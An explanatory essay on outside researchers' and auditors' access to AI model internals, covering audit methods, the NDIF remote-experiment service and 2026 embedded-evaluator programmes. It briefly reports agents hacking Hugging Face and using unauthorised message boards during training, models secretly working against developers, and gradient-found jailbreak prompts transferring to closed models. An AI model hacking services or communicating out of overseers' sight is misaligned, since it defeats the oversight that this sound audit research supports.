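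Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly in universities, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One gave the example of telling a model to call certain words x and y and then continuing the conversation with those names. GPT-4 did this easily, but the best downloadable models had trouble. The complaint about missing abilities is much weaker now that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

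Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models behind the APIs. One had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, but learned after publication that the model had probably never had that training.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" that offers more information about each model, logits with a choice of sampling methods, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left out reading and changing activations because that access is sensitive and interpretability methods were still immature. Interpretability researchers, who needed the deepest access, would have gained the least. The second reason is weaker today, since OpenAI has used such methods to trace emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o.

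A service could in principle meet most of the needs in their taxonomy:

| What a researcher wants | Can a service provide it without handing over the weights? |
|---|---|
| Logits for any token | Yes |
| A stable version | Yes, while the provider keeps its promise |
| A custom training objective | Yes, as Tinker does for open-weight models |
| Reading and changing activations | Yes, with limits to protect the weights |
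| Training data and saved copies from training | Yes, if the developer agrees; the final weights don't include them either |
| Work offline or on the researcher's own hardware | No |
| A copy that nobody can withdraw | No |
| Experiments that the provider can't see or forbid | No |

### Are replies enough for an audit?

The case for deeper access is strongest in safety audits, where outsiders check whether a model is dangerous. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of access. Black-box auditors can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box auditors can also read the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access adds training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

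They object to black-box audits mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one prompt in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Auditors actually choose their prompts deliberately, so the result depends on how well they guess which ones will cause failures.

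Black-box auditors also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. They can ask the model to explain its decisions, but its explanations often don't match how it made those decisions. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who did this with open-source models and then tried the resulting prompts on the closed models. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show.

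Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Prompting the model can reveal cases of pandering but can't rule it out. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a probe to detect whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe failed, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

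The reasoning is sound, but the test would rarely give such a reassuring result, because a capable model normally keeps track of what a user has just told it. If the probe succeeded, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model used the information. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a more convincing example, because OpenAI found a warning sign in the activations of a model whose replies had passed the misalignment test.

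*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because outputs show how a system actually behaves and deeper access carries more risk. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards against leaks. An API could run white-box tests on the developer's servers without releasing the weights. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company, much as more than 300 international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws could bind these auditors to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. They also say that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. But Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make an API comprehensive,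 flexible and secure at once.

### How a remote experiment works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers free remote access to the internals of large open-weight models. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF, and the US National Science Foundation supports it. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a programming library.

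Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment sets three of the model's activations to 10, which can make it continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, without the weights, and writes a few lines of Python. These lines name the prompt, the layer, the three activations and their new value, and mark the output as something to save.
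2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment yet. It turns the code into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model's own computation.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is too big for one machine, each part of the system gets the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the weights.
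5. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server changes the three activations at the last token, and the remaining layers continue from the new values.
6. The server stores the output that the researcher asked to save, and NNsight downloads it.

A researcher could use the same process to save activations for a probe or to add a steering vector. NNsight also supports gradients, changes to weights and training loops. Each researcher's changes apply only to their own request, so many people can share one loaded model. A researcher can also save the graph and share it so that someone else can repeat the experiment.

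NDIF is useful even though its users could download the models, because many can't afford to run them. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, gives Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that is available but not really accessible to many people. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then.

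Researchers can't use NDIF to study Claude or GPT-6, because it hosts only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that closed developers could technically offer a similar service, and encourage them to do so. Anthropic had already built a remote inspection tool called Garçon for its own researchers. But Garçon lets them run any code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. That may be acceptable for trusted employees, but offering the same access to outsiders would be expensive and risky.

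### What closed developers offered in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators usually got little more than an early look at a model's replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most current third-party evaluations typically rely on black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also found that evaluators often had no access to internals, and that they had days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI's researcher access programme subsidised use of its models but didn't give researchers access to their internals.

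Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that reasoning is text the models write, not their activations.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators worked at OpenAI over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. Redwood Research reports that the agreement excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May.

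Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers let evaluators work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups.

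| Group | Arrangement with OpenAI | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers inside the company | Model internals, to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
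| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |

Goodfire's project is the clearest case of an outside group studying a closed model's internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

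### Why don't companies offer more?

The more of a model's computation a company shows, the more outsiders can learn about how the model is built. BLOOM, for example, calculates about 250,000 logits from a final row of only 14,336 numbers. The logits can't vary independently, so someone who saw enough complete sets of logits could work out the length of that row. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that even log probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Companies therefore have a reason to return log probabilities for only a few tokens, or not at all.

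Activations reveal even more, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to them could approximately reconstruct the weights. A company could log every request and limit how many activations each researcher saves. But if the limit were too low, researchers couldn't collect enough examples to train a good probe.

Every additional feature also takes staff time to build, secure and support, and the employees who know how to do this may be busy with the company's products. Keeping old models available requires hardware. Running one model on an eight-GPU server at $24 an hour, the estimated cost for Kimi K3, would cost about $210,000 a year. A company could reduce this by loading old models only when researchers book time on them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards for evaluations and a dedicated contact person would save staff time.

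Technical solutions won't help a researcher if the company refuses them access. The company decides who gets access and which questions they may ask, so it can turn away a critic and give a security reason that outsiders can't check. Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving these decisions to a board that is independent of the company's research, or to a separate organisation.

Researchers given access by a company may still be unable to publish everything they find. Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo's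 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

### Who would be satisfied with this?

Auditors could gain the most from deeper access. For many safety questions, working inside a company is better than having the weights, because auditors there can see training records and internal test results and talk to the people who built the model. They still need enough time and the right to publish unwelcome findings.

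Many interpretability researchers would also be satisfied if companies offered something like NDIF for closed models. Researchers could then read activations, test steering vectors and repeat one another's experiments on the models that people use most. Placements inside companies can't meet this demand because they go to a handful of established groups. A student or a volunteer group like EleutherAI would need a service with open applications and fair admission rules.

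Structured access would do much less for companies that want independence. Reading a model's activations doesn't help them keep the model after its developer retires it, move it to another host or process confidential data on their own machines. Some businesses might pay a provider to run a probe that warns them of made-up answers, but they would still depend on that provider.
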